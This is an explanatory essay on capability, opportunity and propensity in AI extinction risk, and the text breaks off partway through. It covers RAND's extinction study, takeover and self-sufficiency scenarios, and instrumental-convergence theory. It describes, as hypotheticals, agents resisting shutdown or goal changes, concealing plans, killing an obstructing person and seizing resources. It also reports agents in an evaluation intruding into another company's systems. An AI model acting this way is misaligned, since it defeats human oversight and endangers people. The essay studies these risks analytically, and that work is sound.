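# Capability versus action in advanced AI: why a system able to cause human extinction need not choose to

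## What is the difference between what an AI system could do and what it would do?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do tasks which otherwise require human thought. The best known are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can write, reason and program. They can also act when developers connect them to other software. Some researchers think that more advanced systems could cause human extinction. Assessing that claim means asking both whether a system could kill everyone and whether it would do so if it could. A surgeon could kill almost any patient during an operation, but patients are right not to worry much about this, because surgeons are very unlikely to do it. Much of the disagreement about AI and extinction is over whether people could have similar confidence in an AI system that was able to kill everyone.

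### Capability, opportunity and propensity

A capability is something a system would reliably succeed in doing if it tried. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapted this definition from an older analysis of human abilities. The word "reliably" excludes luck. In their example, a program that picks each next word at random would occasionally answer a hard question correctly, but it would still have almost no abilities.

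Harding and Sharadin turn the condition "if it tried", which sounds like a claim about a machine's mind, into a test of behaviour. An output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked "What is 23 + 34?" If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 will change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" will not. A model told to output 57 whatever the question fails this test, even though its answer is right. An evaluator who follows their procedure discards the cases in which the model was not attempting the task and counts successes among the rest.

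A refusal is therefore not evidence of inability. A model that declines every request for help with a weapon may still be fully able to help. Ability does not imply a motive either. Harding and Sharadin's examples of ordinary ability claims include the remark that an asteroid, which has no motives, can cause a mass extinction.

Opportunity is the access, tools and circumstances that let a system use a capability. Harding and Sharadin discuss a model behind a perfect content filter, a second program that stops every harmful output before it reaches anyone. In their view, the model keeps its general ability but lacks the ability in that deployment. If the filter is removed, the model regains the ability without learning anything new. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) want evaluators to record the tools, interface and computing budget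 available to a model during a test, because the results may not hold under other conditions.

A system's propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring propensities, gives an example of a question with no correct answer: would you prefer $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500? Skill at arithmetic helps in comparing the options but doesn't determine which to choose. AI developers also distinguish capability from propensity. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of one model, defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. The two can vary separately. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that safe conduct was largely independent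 of general capability.

### Extinction, takeover and disempowerment

A capability is the ability to do a particular thing, and warnings about AI refer to several outcomes, of which extinction is the narrowest. In a takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against human wishes, where power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds the irreversible collapse of civilisation, in which people remain alive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable future.

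Human extinction would also be disempowerment, so disempowerment is at least as probable as extinction, and it is a mistake to quote a probability for one as if it applied to the other. Humanity could also be disempowered without going extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a humanity that survives, even prospers materially, but has permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. This could happen without a takeover if institutions handed decisions to AI systems a few at a time until nobody had a realistic way of taking them back. Delegation alone is not disempowerment while people keep real decision rights and can replace the systems. A takeover could also happen without anyone being killed. Extinction could happen without a takeover if, for example, a system set off a lethal disaster and then stopped running when the power stations did.

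Claims of global disaster and of human extinction need separate evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many scattered places and in different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone.

### Goals and expected utility

An agent is a system that selects actions in pursuit of goals, and its goals largely explain its propensities. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal, as most people want money for what it buys. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals. Sienicki and Sienicki write that resources, continued operation and freedom of action could become instrumentally valuable to an AI system even when none of them is a final goal,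 but that whether this happens depends on the system and its constraints.

Saying that an AI system has a goal need not imply that it has feelings or consciousness. As with Harding and Sharadin's use of "trying", the goal can be whatever best explains and predicts the system's behaviour as circumstances change.

Economists and philosophers have a standard model of how a consistent agent chooses. Give each possible outcome *o* a number, its utility U(*o*), for how good it is by the agent's own goals. The expected utility of an act *a* is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the act makes each outcome:

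EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent picks the act with the highest total. In the question about the three gambles, the average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so an agent whose utility is simply money takes the 50% chance of $30. An agent for which $30 is less than twice as good as $10 does better with the certain $10. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. Real systems, like real people, fit the model only roughly, but it makes one thing easy to state exactly, namely what it would mean for an agent to care whether people live. Split its utility into two parts:

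U(*o*) = G(*o*) + *w* × L(*o*)

G measures how well the outcome serves everything else the agent wants. L is 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it does not, and *w* is the weight the agent gives to survival. If *w* is negative, the agent is hostile and counts human extinction as a gain in itself. If *w* is zero, the agent is indifferent to whether people live. If *w* is positive, the agent favors survival, but it will still choose a course that certainly kills everyone over one that certainly does not if the gain in G is larger than *w*.

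A misaligned system is one whose goals differ, slightly or greatly, from what its designers intended. The term covers both an assistant that flatters its users a little too much and an agent with a negative *w*, so knowing that a system is misaligned is not enough to tell whether it is dangerous. An aligned system could also be dangerous if its designers wanted to kill people and built it to share that aim.

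### Four ways to cause an extinction

An agent might bring about human extinction as an end, as a means, as a side effect it foresees and accepts, or by accident. We can tell these apart by imagining that the agent acts but everyone unexpectedly survives, and asking what the agent has lost.

If the system sought human extinction as an end in itself, it has failed if people survive. Such a system is hostile in the plain sense, whether or not it has anything like hatred, and this corresponds to a negative *w*.

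If an agent caused human extinction as a means to some other goal, it did so because people were in its way, perhaps because they could switch it off. Survivors would matter to its plan only to the extent that they could still interfere, and any equally easy way of preventing interference would have worked just as well. Similarly, health workers eradicated the smallpox virus in the 1970s to end a disease, which required no hostility toward the virus.

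When deaths are a foreseen side effect, they don't help the agent achieve its goal. An agent might cover farmland with machinery because it wants the machinery, expecting people to starve, but its plan would work just as well if they survived. Similarly, a company might flood a valley for a reservoir, knowing this will kill the only population of some fish in the stream below, but the reservoir would be just as useful if the fish lived.

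In an accident, unlike in all of these cases, the agent does not foresee the result. Its *w* may be large and positive, but it assigned the wrong probabilities to the outcomes. The sailors who brought rats and pigs to Mauritius had no plan concerning the dodo. An agent that cared about people would have avoided the accident if it had had better information, whereas an agent that kills as an end, as a means or as an accepted side effect already has that information and acts anyway.

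An AI would have to be hostile to seek extinction as an end, but not to cause it as a means or a side effect. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that catastrophic behaviour does not imply malevolent intention, because a badly specified objective or an unexpected generalisation from training can also produce it. But hostility affects how far the killing is likely to go. A hostile agent has a reason to hunt down every survivor. An agent that kills as a means has a reason to stop once nobody left can interfere, and one that kills as a side effect has no reason to touch people who are not in the way. Either could stop well short of extinction unless its project required the whole planet.

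### The risk as a product of probabilities

These concepts combine into a short formula. Fix a period, say the next few decades. Let C be the event that some AI system becomes capable of killing everyone, O that such a system has the opportunity, and A that it acts, which means that it knowingly takes a course that kills everyone. Then

P(C and O and A) = P(C) × P(O | C) × P(A | C and O)

The upright bar means "given". The formula has no separate factor for success because the definition of capability already includes reliable success. The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any three events, whether or not they are independent, provided that each factor is conditional on the ones before it.

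The numbers in this example are invented and are not anyone's estimates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a capable system appears and, if it does, a 40% chance that it has the opportunity. The chance of both is 20%. In the table, both chances stay fixed and only the last factor changes.

| Chance that it acts, given capability and opportunity (invented) | Resulting chance of extinction by this route |
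|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% |

Two people could fully agree about the technology and the safeguards, yet reach estimates that differ by a factor of 100 just because they disagree about the system's goals. Evidence about capability and opportunity establishes only the upper limit of 20%.

The last factor is the chance that at least one capable system with an opportunity acts at some point in the period, so a small chance for each system can add up. If 100 systems each had an independent 0.5% chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Copies of a single model are far from independent, though. If they share the same goals, they may all act or all refrain, and the total chance then stays much closer to 0.5%.

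The factors can also affect one another. Developers tend to give more access to systems they trust, so good conduct in testing can both lower the estimate for A and raise the true value of O. An agent that seeks more access may also create its own opportunity.

Sienicki and Sienicki object to any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and the other factors, because it obscures how much the routes to catastrophe differ. Their objection is sound against a formula that claims to cover every route, but the product above covers only the one in which an AI system knowingly kills everyone. Accidents need their own term, since a system too weak to exterminate people on purpose might still do so by accident. Human misuse also needs its own term, because there a person makes the decisive choice. A full estimate must include these other routes without counting any overlap twice.

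### The public argument of autumn 2026

The difference between "could" and "would" became a public dispute in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports Coxon's forecast that AI systems will soon surpass people, with the ability to break into any computer, transform a whole field of work almost at once and "acquire real power and resources". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed in a reply post that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote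 in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction" (Fortune, 2026).

"Could" can express an ability, as in "she could lift that," or a possibility, as in "it could rain." Hubinger's percentage shows that the post used the word in the second sense, for a probability that already accounts for every factor. A reader who took it in the first sense would learn only that AI will be very powerful, and might then assume that it would cause extinction.

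Supplying the rest in that way means inferring will from ability. Coxon's list of what future systems will be able to do covers capability and, because it includes acquiring resources, opportunity, but it doesn't cover what the systems would want. Anyone who concluded from that list alone that extinction would follow would be assuming, without noticing, a 100% chance that the systems would choose to cause it. Hubinger did not argue that way. The post goes on to say that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", where superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. That is a reason to doubt that anyone will control what such a system chooses to do, and it fits with Hubinger's view, which Maxwell also reports, that the models of the day posed little risk. But even if nobody knows how to give a system the intended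 goals, it is still a long step to conclude that its goals will lead it to kill everyone.

Hubinger's post does not break down its 10% figure, and some of the 10% may come from misuse or accident. If all of it came from AI systems acting on their own goals, each of the three factors would have to exceed 10%, because a product of probabilities cannot be larger than any of its factors. If the three were equal, each would be above 46%. The events would also all have to happen within ten years.

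Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* to putting a number on existential risk from AI, because nobody has observed an extinction that AI caused and no established field has a record of predicting one. This is a fair complaint about precision, and readers should not treat 10% as a measurement, but the complaint applies equally to a confident estimate of 0.01%.

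The opposite mistake is to infer that AI is safe because it has no malice. The best-known source of this argument is *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. LeCun argued that AI never had to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. He has also argued, in a post that The Decoder reported, that intelligence and dominance are separate even among people, since the cleverest person in a company is often not the boss. In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* (October 2026), the sociologist Ellis Cashmore argued that people imagine AI rising against them because they assume it has human emotions and drives, which machines lack.

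This is a good answer to the inference from ability to will, because evolution explains much of the human appetite for rank and intelligence alone does not produce it. But the argument does not prove that AI is safe, because it rules out a negative *w* and not a *w* of zero. An indifferent agent could notice, without any survival instinct, that it cannot finish a task after someone has switched it off. Cashmore concedes something close to this, allowing that an unfeeling system that modified its own code to compete for resources could develop tendencies toward self-preservation. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had already argued more generally, in reply to the writer Michael Shermer, that supposing a superintelligence must have consciousness or emotions before it can threaten anyone is itself a way of picturing it as human.

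The journalist Carl Franzen argued in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that an AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. This claim is much stronger than LeCun's, because it implies that *w* will be large and positive in any system intelligent enough to pose the threat. It contradicts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If Franzen is right, the last factor is close to zero for deliberate killing, however capable the systems become. People could still train AI systems for destructive missions and deploy them, which Franzen considers the larger danger.

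## What would an AI system need in order to cause human extinction?

### The RAND study

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI system could have the capability and opportunity to cause human extinction. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether a system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The team did not count catastrophes that left survivors.

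The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to refute it using nuclear war, disease and climate change, three threats often called existential. The team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species, which set a high bar for extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 4,000 out of 8 billion, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in every two million.

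The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, reports that the team could not tell whether disease was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them by other means. People could survive ordinary warming by moving, as far as the poles if necessary, but deliberately manufacturing much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that AI's role in it was unclear.

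So the hypothesis did not come through intact. Vermeer's own summary is that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not impossible. In any of the three scenarios, the system would need four things:

1. an objective of causing human extinction;
2. control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
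4. the ability to carry on without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks a system lacking any one of these would fail, but that developers might build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. AI systems have since shown some ability to gain unauthorized access to computer systems. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions an evaluation at OpenAI during which about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Such an intrusion is still far from controlling weapons or chemical plants.

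### Is an objective of extinction necessary?

Vermeer calls all four requirements capabilities, but the first is a goal, and a study of capability already assumes that the system attempts to cause extinction. Still, the first requirement implies that extinction would not be a by-product of pursuing another goal. RAND's reason is that each scenario involves a series of very difficult steps, so none could happen by accident. In the climate scenario, people would notice such a large project and stop it unless the system concealed it, and a system that conceals a project is carrying it out deliberately.

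This is a strong argument against accidental extinction in these three scenarios, but a weaker one against killing people as a means to another goal or as a foreseen side effect. Concealment shows that a system is doing something people would oppose, which need not be causing extinction. The system also no longer needs to hide once nobody can interfere. After that, its industry could overheat or poison the planet and kill everyone, even if the system had no aim concerning people.

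A mass extinction can also happen without any objective behind it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in a 2023 essay sceptical of extinction by AI, describe how plants diversified rapidly in the Late Devonian period and changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped to cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. They use the example to make a different point, that the more intelligent species does not always win. Unlike Devonian animals, humans could recognise the cause and try to stop it, so RAND's argument holds for as long as they have the power to stop it.

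The first requirement is therefore not always necessary. A system that was indifferent to human survival, or gave it too little weight, could also knowingly do something that kills everyone.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied to RAND a month after the study came out. It argued that conquerors seldom take a territory by killing everyone in it. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI system that gained lasting control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if it chose to, without needing a single weapon able to kill everyone.

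In RAND's scenarios, much of the difficulty comes from people who could resist, hide or cut themselves off. The objection is right that lasting control would remove most of this difficulty. The system would already hold the physical systems it needed, would have little reason to conceal anything, and could spend decades replacing human labour with machines. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded. Their surrender shows that conquest may require few deaths, but it doesn't show how a system without an army would achieve it. To take control, an AI would first need something like RAND's second and third requirements.

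Having control would not in itself give an AI system a reason to kill everyone. If a system gained the abilities on RAND's list through a takeover, whether it then caused extinction would depend almost entirely on its goals.

Other researchers expect loss of control to come before extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post in which the researcher David Dalrymple put an irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while they still needed people for important physical work.

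### What can a study of known technologies show?

The Observatory's other objection was that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate. A superintelligence might invent something that nobody at RAND would have thought of. If a known technology could be used to kill everyone, the discovery of other technologies would not change that, although new defences might. RAND's results on disease and climate are therefore evidence about the least that a very advanced system might be able to do. Its result on nuclear weapons, however, is not evidence about what such a system could do by other means, including technologies that don't exist yet.

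The method still has considerable merit, because some of the obstacles are physical facts, such as the number of warheads and the distances between human settlements, which greater intelligence alone does not change. A system also needs more than intelligence to have power. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system may excel at mathematics, science or programming and still have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it. Its power also depends on its resources, the decisions people let it make and whether it can coordinate with others.

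An appeal to unknown inventions is also hard to evaluate, because nobody can refute it and it doesn't provide a probability. RAND's scenarios at least contain claims that other people can check, and they led to recommendations that would help regardless of an AI system's goals: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the gases in question and better surveillance for pandemics. Vermeer also supports AI safety research but opposes shutting down AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. That argument against a shutdown depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and a study of whether AI could cause extinction doesn't estimate that likelihood.

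### Dependence on people

RAND's fourth requirement matters because people build, power and repair the machines that AI systems run on. According to CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a think-tank report on the American workforce, data centres need electricians, pipefitters, welders and labourers, and industry leaders increasingly see labour as a limit alongside chips and power. Richards and colleagues write that other work would also have to run without people before a superintelligence could regard humanity as superfluous, including mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the laying of internet cables.

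Because of this dependence, a disaster that killed enough people would also cut off the system's power, leaving it unable to find the survivors. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records one sceptic's version of this argument, which is that superintelligence will arrive before AI can sustain itself, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some humans would survive. The argument is strongest where the system would have to act again after the collapse to cause extinction, for example by reaching isolated communities that a pandemic had missed. It is weaker against a harm that would continue after the machines had stopped.

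A system's dependence on people can also affect what it would choose. Cotra writes that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before killing every last person, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". That is a reason for restraint only if the system's goals require it to keep running.

Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model of the dependence. In their model, some AI activity helps people and the rest harms them, and both effects grow as AI systems become more numerous relative to people, up to a ceiling. No AI in the model needs to have extinction as an objective. Natural selection among AI systems determines the share of activity that helps people. Call this share *f*. Let *b* be the strength of the benefit, *h* the strength of the harm, *g* the rate at which the human population would grow without AI, and *m* the ceiling on AI's influence. At that ceiling, the human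 growth rate is

*g* + *m* × (*f* × *b* − (1 − *f*) × *h*)

This is positive only if

*f* > (*h* − *g*/*m*) / (*b* + *h*)

If benefit and harm are equally strong and *g* is close to zero, the human population will eventually fall unless more than about half of the activity helps people.

The AI population also suffers occasional shared failures, after which the systems need repair. If only people can repair them, Lo and Zhao prove that the human population cannot shrink to zero. As people become fewer, they can repair less, so each failure does more damage to the AI population, which then does less harm to people. This protection disappears if AI systems can repair themselves well enough to outgrow humanity unaided. In 1,000 simulations with partial self-repair that differed only in when the failures happened, *f* rose above the required level within ten human generations in 52% of cases.

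Even when AI depends wholly on people, the proof is less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers gradual harm but not a single act that kills most of humanity at once. It also assumes that the human population can recover after becoming extremely small, whereas a real species may die out once too few members remain.

### How long will AI need people?

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) says two developments would end AI's dependence on humans: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Cotra combines these in the idea of a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, with their chips, power supply and robots, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Self-sufficiency requires opportunity as well as capability, since a system that could run a power station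 may not have the robots to do it. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Lee gave less than a 10% chance of AI becoming self-sufficient within 20 years, a median estimate of 50 years, and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even after it works. Six years before the debate, sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to appear everywhere, but they still hadn't. A robot that needs repair after a week is also a poor substitute for a human body, which can work for decades. And much of the knowledge industry needs is not written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the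 rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, so better AI would make existing designs much more useful. Companies have a financial reason to train AI on the unwritten knowledge of chip workers, and a sufficiently capable system could work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. It might also invent a way to sustain itself without humanoid robots. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks a radically different technology could take decades to develop.

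Richards and colleagues expected each step towards full automation to give people a chance to intervene, but that is true only if people are willing to stop. Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can to make production faster and cheaper. In that case, people would remove this limit on AI's capability for ordinary commercial reasons, without any AI system having to plan it.

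The change could also be gradual. Cotra guesses that sustaining the present AI population takes tens of millions of people. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI system might be able to coerce them or find enough willing helpers. The system still could not kill everyone without losing its workforce, but it would no longer need the rest of humanity. Cotra would like researchers to map who does what in AI production and track how many people it needs over time.

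## Why might a system with almost any goal seek resources and power?

An AI system that could control weapons, conceal its plans and run without human help would still need a reason to do these things. Nobody knows what final goals future systems will have, but the thesis of instrumental convergence offers a way to predict some of what they would do without knowing those goals. Similarly, we can guess that a stranger would rather have more money than less without knowing what the stranger would spend it on.

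*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the thesis the form that most later authors use, which is that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge that a person has to resist. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with most of their plans, but we would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

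### Survival, stable goals, self-improvement and resources

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose utility depends only on how many chess games it wins against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, even without the survival instinct that LeCun says machines lack. If it expected a particular roboticist to keep trying, it would have a reason to kill that person, because it is an indifferent agent (*w* = 0) and nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

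Bostrom's argument that an agent will try to survive applies to goals that extend some way into the future, so an agent that wanted only to win the current game would have no reason to outlast it. A program that can copy itself exactly also has little reason to protect any one copy, as long as others pursue the same goal. Omohundro thinks each copy would usually still try to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

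The robot would also resist a change to its goals. Suppose its owner wants it to play checkers as well. The robot judges this change by its current goals, which make a future with some checkers worse because it contains less chess. Bostrom considers keeping the same goals an even more basic motive than survival for software agents, which can easily move to new hardware but would stop working toward their present goals if they no longer had them.

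In some cases, though, an agent could gain by changing its own goals. If other agents can inspect its goals, they may refuse to make a deal with it unless it values keeping promises as an end in itself, so it could benefit from coming to value that. It might adopt a desire to take revenge, even when doing so would harm its other goals, to deter attackers. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if that part takes up too much storage and will probably never matter. Bostrom notes that people sometimes accept such changes willingly, as when someone decides to have a child and expects to come to value that child in a way they do not yet.

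Self-improvement helps with most goals because a system can keep using a better method once it has found one. If the chess robot discovers a faster way to search for moves, it plays better from then on. But an error that altered its goals would also affect everything it did later, so it has a reason to understand its own design before changing it. Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that denying a system access to its own code might not stop it from improving itself, because a capable system would treat the barrier as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a separate program to do the improved calculations.

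However, greater intelligence is not always worth the resources it takes. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice might also gain little from learning more itself. An agent has the strongest reason to improve its intelligence if it has very ambitious goals and could become the first superintelligence, and so gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

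Resources help with most goals because most projects use them. The chess robot could benefit from more computing power, and from money for books and tutors. Omohundro concludes that it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks, since its utility function penalizes neither.

Even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. Each further check slightly raises its expected utility. If acquiring more resources has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for them, it always has a reason to acquire more and keep checking.

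The condition that an agent can gain resources without giving anything up is important. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals might have to give up very little, because it could launch a single self-reproducing spacecraft whose descendants would collect resources across much of the universe. An agent without that technology might find that more resources were not worth what it had to give up for them, and an agent with equally powerful competitors might find that they had already taken everything within reach. The informal arguments therefore identify a reason for agents to seek survival, stable goals, intelligence and resources, but they don't establish how often that reason outweighs the drawbacks.

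### Why more options attract most agents

A small calculation makes the idea more exact. Suppose an agent must choose between a fixed outcome, A, and a position from which it can pick freely among *n* other outcomes. We know nothing about its goals, so we assign values to all *n* + 1 outcomes at random, without ties and without favoring any outcome over another. The agent chooses A only if A is the best of them all, which has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). It therefore chooses the position with more options with probability

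1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1)

| Number of other outcomes, *n* | Chance that a random agent gives up A for the options |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

The chance never reaches 100%, because some agents like A best no matter how many options there are. If A is shutdown, an agent that values shutdown above all else will still choose it.

The calculation also assumes that the options differ in ways that matter to agents. If 99 outcomes differ only in a detail that no agent would care about, they amount to a single outcome, and the chance falls back to 50%. A high chance also doesn't mean that agents would sacrifice much for the options. An agent that ranks A second out of a thousand outcomes would choose the best one over A, but might not give up anything significant to get it.

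### Turner's theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves related results for agents that act over many steps. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which the world has a finite number of states and each action moves the agent from one state to another, sometimes randomly. A reward function R assigns a number to every state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, and a discount rate γ (gamma) determines how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

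The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. This differs a little from the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, because it measures how good the available futures are, averaged over the goals an agent might have. For a state *s*,

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*, γ) is the most reward, after discounting, that an agent with reward function R could collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. E means the average over possible reward functions. The fraction in front converts the total to an average per step, so the result stays finite for an agent that cares about the distant future.

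Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a very small world. The agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't return to its starting state. The right-hand room has two places, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room also has two places, but the agent can stay only in the bottom one and must leave the top one at the next step.

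Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent receives the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle in the better of two places. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so either place there has a power of 2/3. From the bottom place on the left, the agent can spend every other step in whichever place is better, but must spend the steps in between at the bottom. If the agent cares almost equally about all future steps, the bottom place therefore has a power of about 0.58, the average of 2/3 and 1/2.

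The first theorem generalises this example and shows that states with more options tend to have more power. Suppose we list all the futures an agent could bring about from each of two states. If the first list contains a copy of the second, after we swap the names of some states, then the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if we take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, the number of shuffled versions that give the first state more power is at least as large as the number that give the second state more power.

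The second theorem is that preserving options tends to be optimal. Suppose each of two actions is the only way into its own region, and the futures in the first region include a copy of those in the second. Then the first action is optimal under at least as many shuffled reward functions as the second. In the small world, swapping the two rooms' rewards turns any reward function that makes the left-hand room strictly better into one that makes the right-hand room strictly better. Because the right-hand room has an extra place to stay, it is also strictly better under some reward functions for which the same swap doesn't make the left-hand room strictly better.

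Another result concerns shutdown and applies to agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives an example in which shutdown has a reward of 3, each place on the left has 2, each place on the right has 1, and every other state has 0. The agent shuts itself down. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and one of the places on the right, the agent goes right instead. Most ways of shuffling the rewards favor staying on, because shutdown is only one state and the agent could settle in several others.

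If we again draw each reward independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1, going right is best for about 47% of these agents, going left for 29% and shutting down for 24%. Shutting down would be best for far fewer agents in a world with more alternatives. In Pac-Man, a player who avoids the ghosts can reach thousands of situations that immediate death rules out. Turner and colleagues prove that if we keep the game's rules but vary the rewards, such agents tend to avoid dying immediately, even though most of the rewards look nothing like the game's own scoring.

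More power does not always make an action better, so these theorems do not follow trivially from the definition of power. The paper describes a world in which one move leads to a position with three possible final states, and another leads to a position with only two of the same three. The first position has more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3, yet moving there is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. For the other two-thirds, the best final state is one of the two shared states, and reaching it through the more powerful position takes longer.

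Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future will accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents. Their theorems do not prove this, and Thorstad argues that they give little support to the much stronger claim that such agents would disempower humanity.

### A more general result

In Turner's model, an agent collects rewards step by step in a world with a fixed set of states. The philosopher Tarsney (2025) wanted a result that did not depend on these assumptions, so in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* he used decision trees, which branch wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes. Each path through the tree ends in one of at least three final outcomes, which are all the agent values. The agent's plan for what to do at every choice gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. An agent in a more powerful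 position can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney then asks what a random agent would do. This is an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utilities come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- it favors no outcome over any other, so that exchanging the utilities of two outcomes never makes the result more or less likely;
- it rules out no range of possible utilities in advance;
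- it gives no probability to an agent that values all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no goals.

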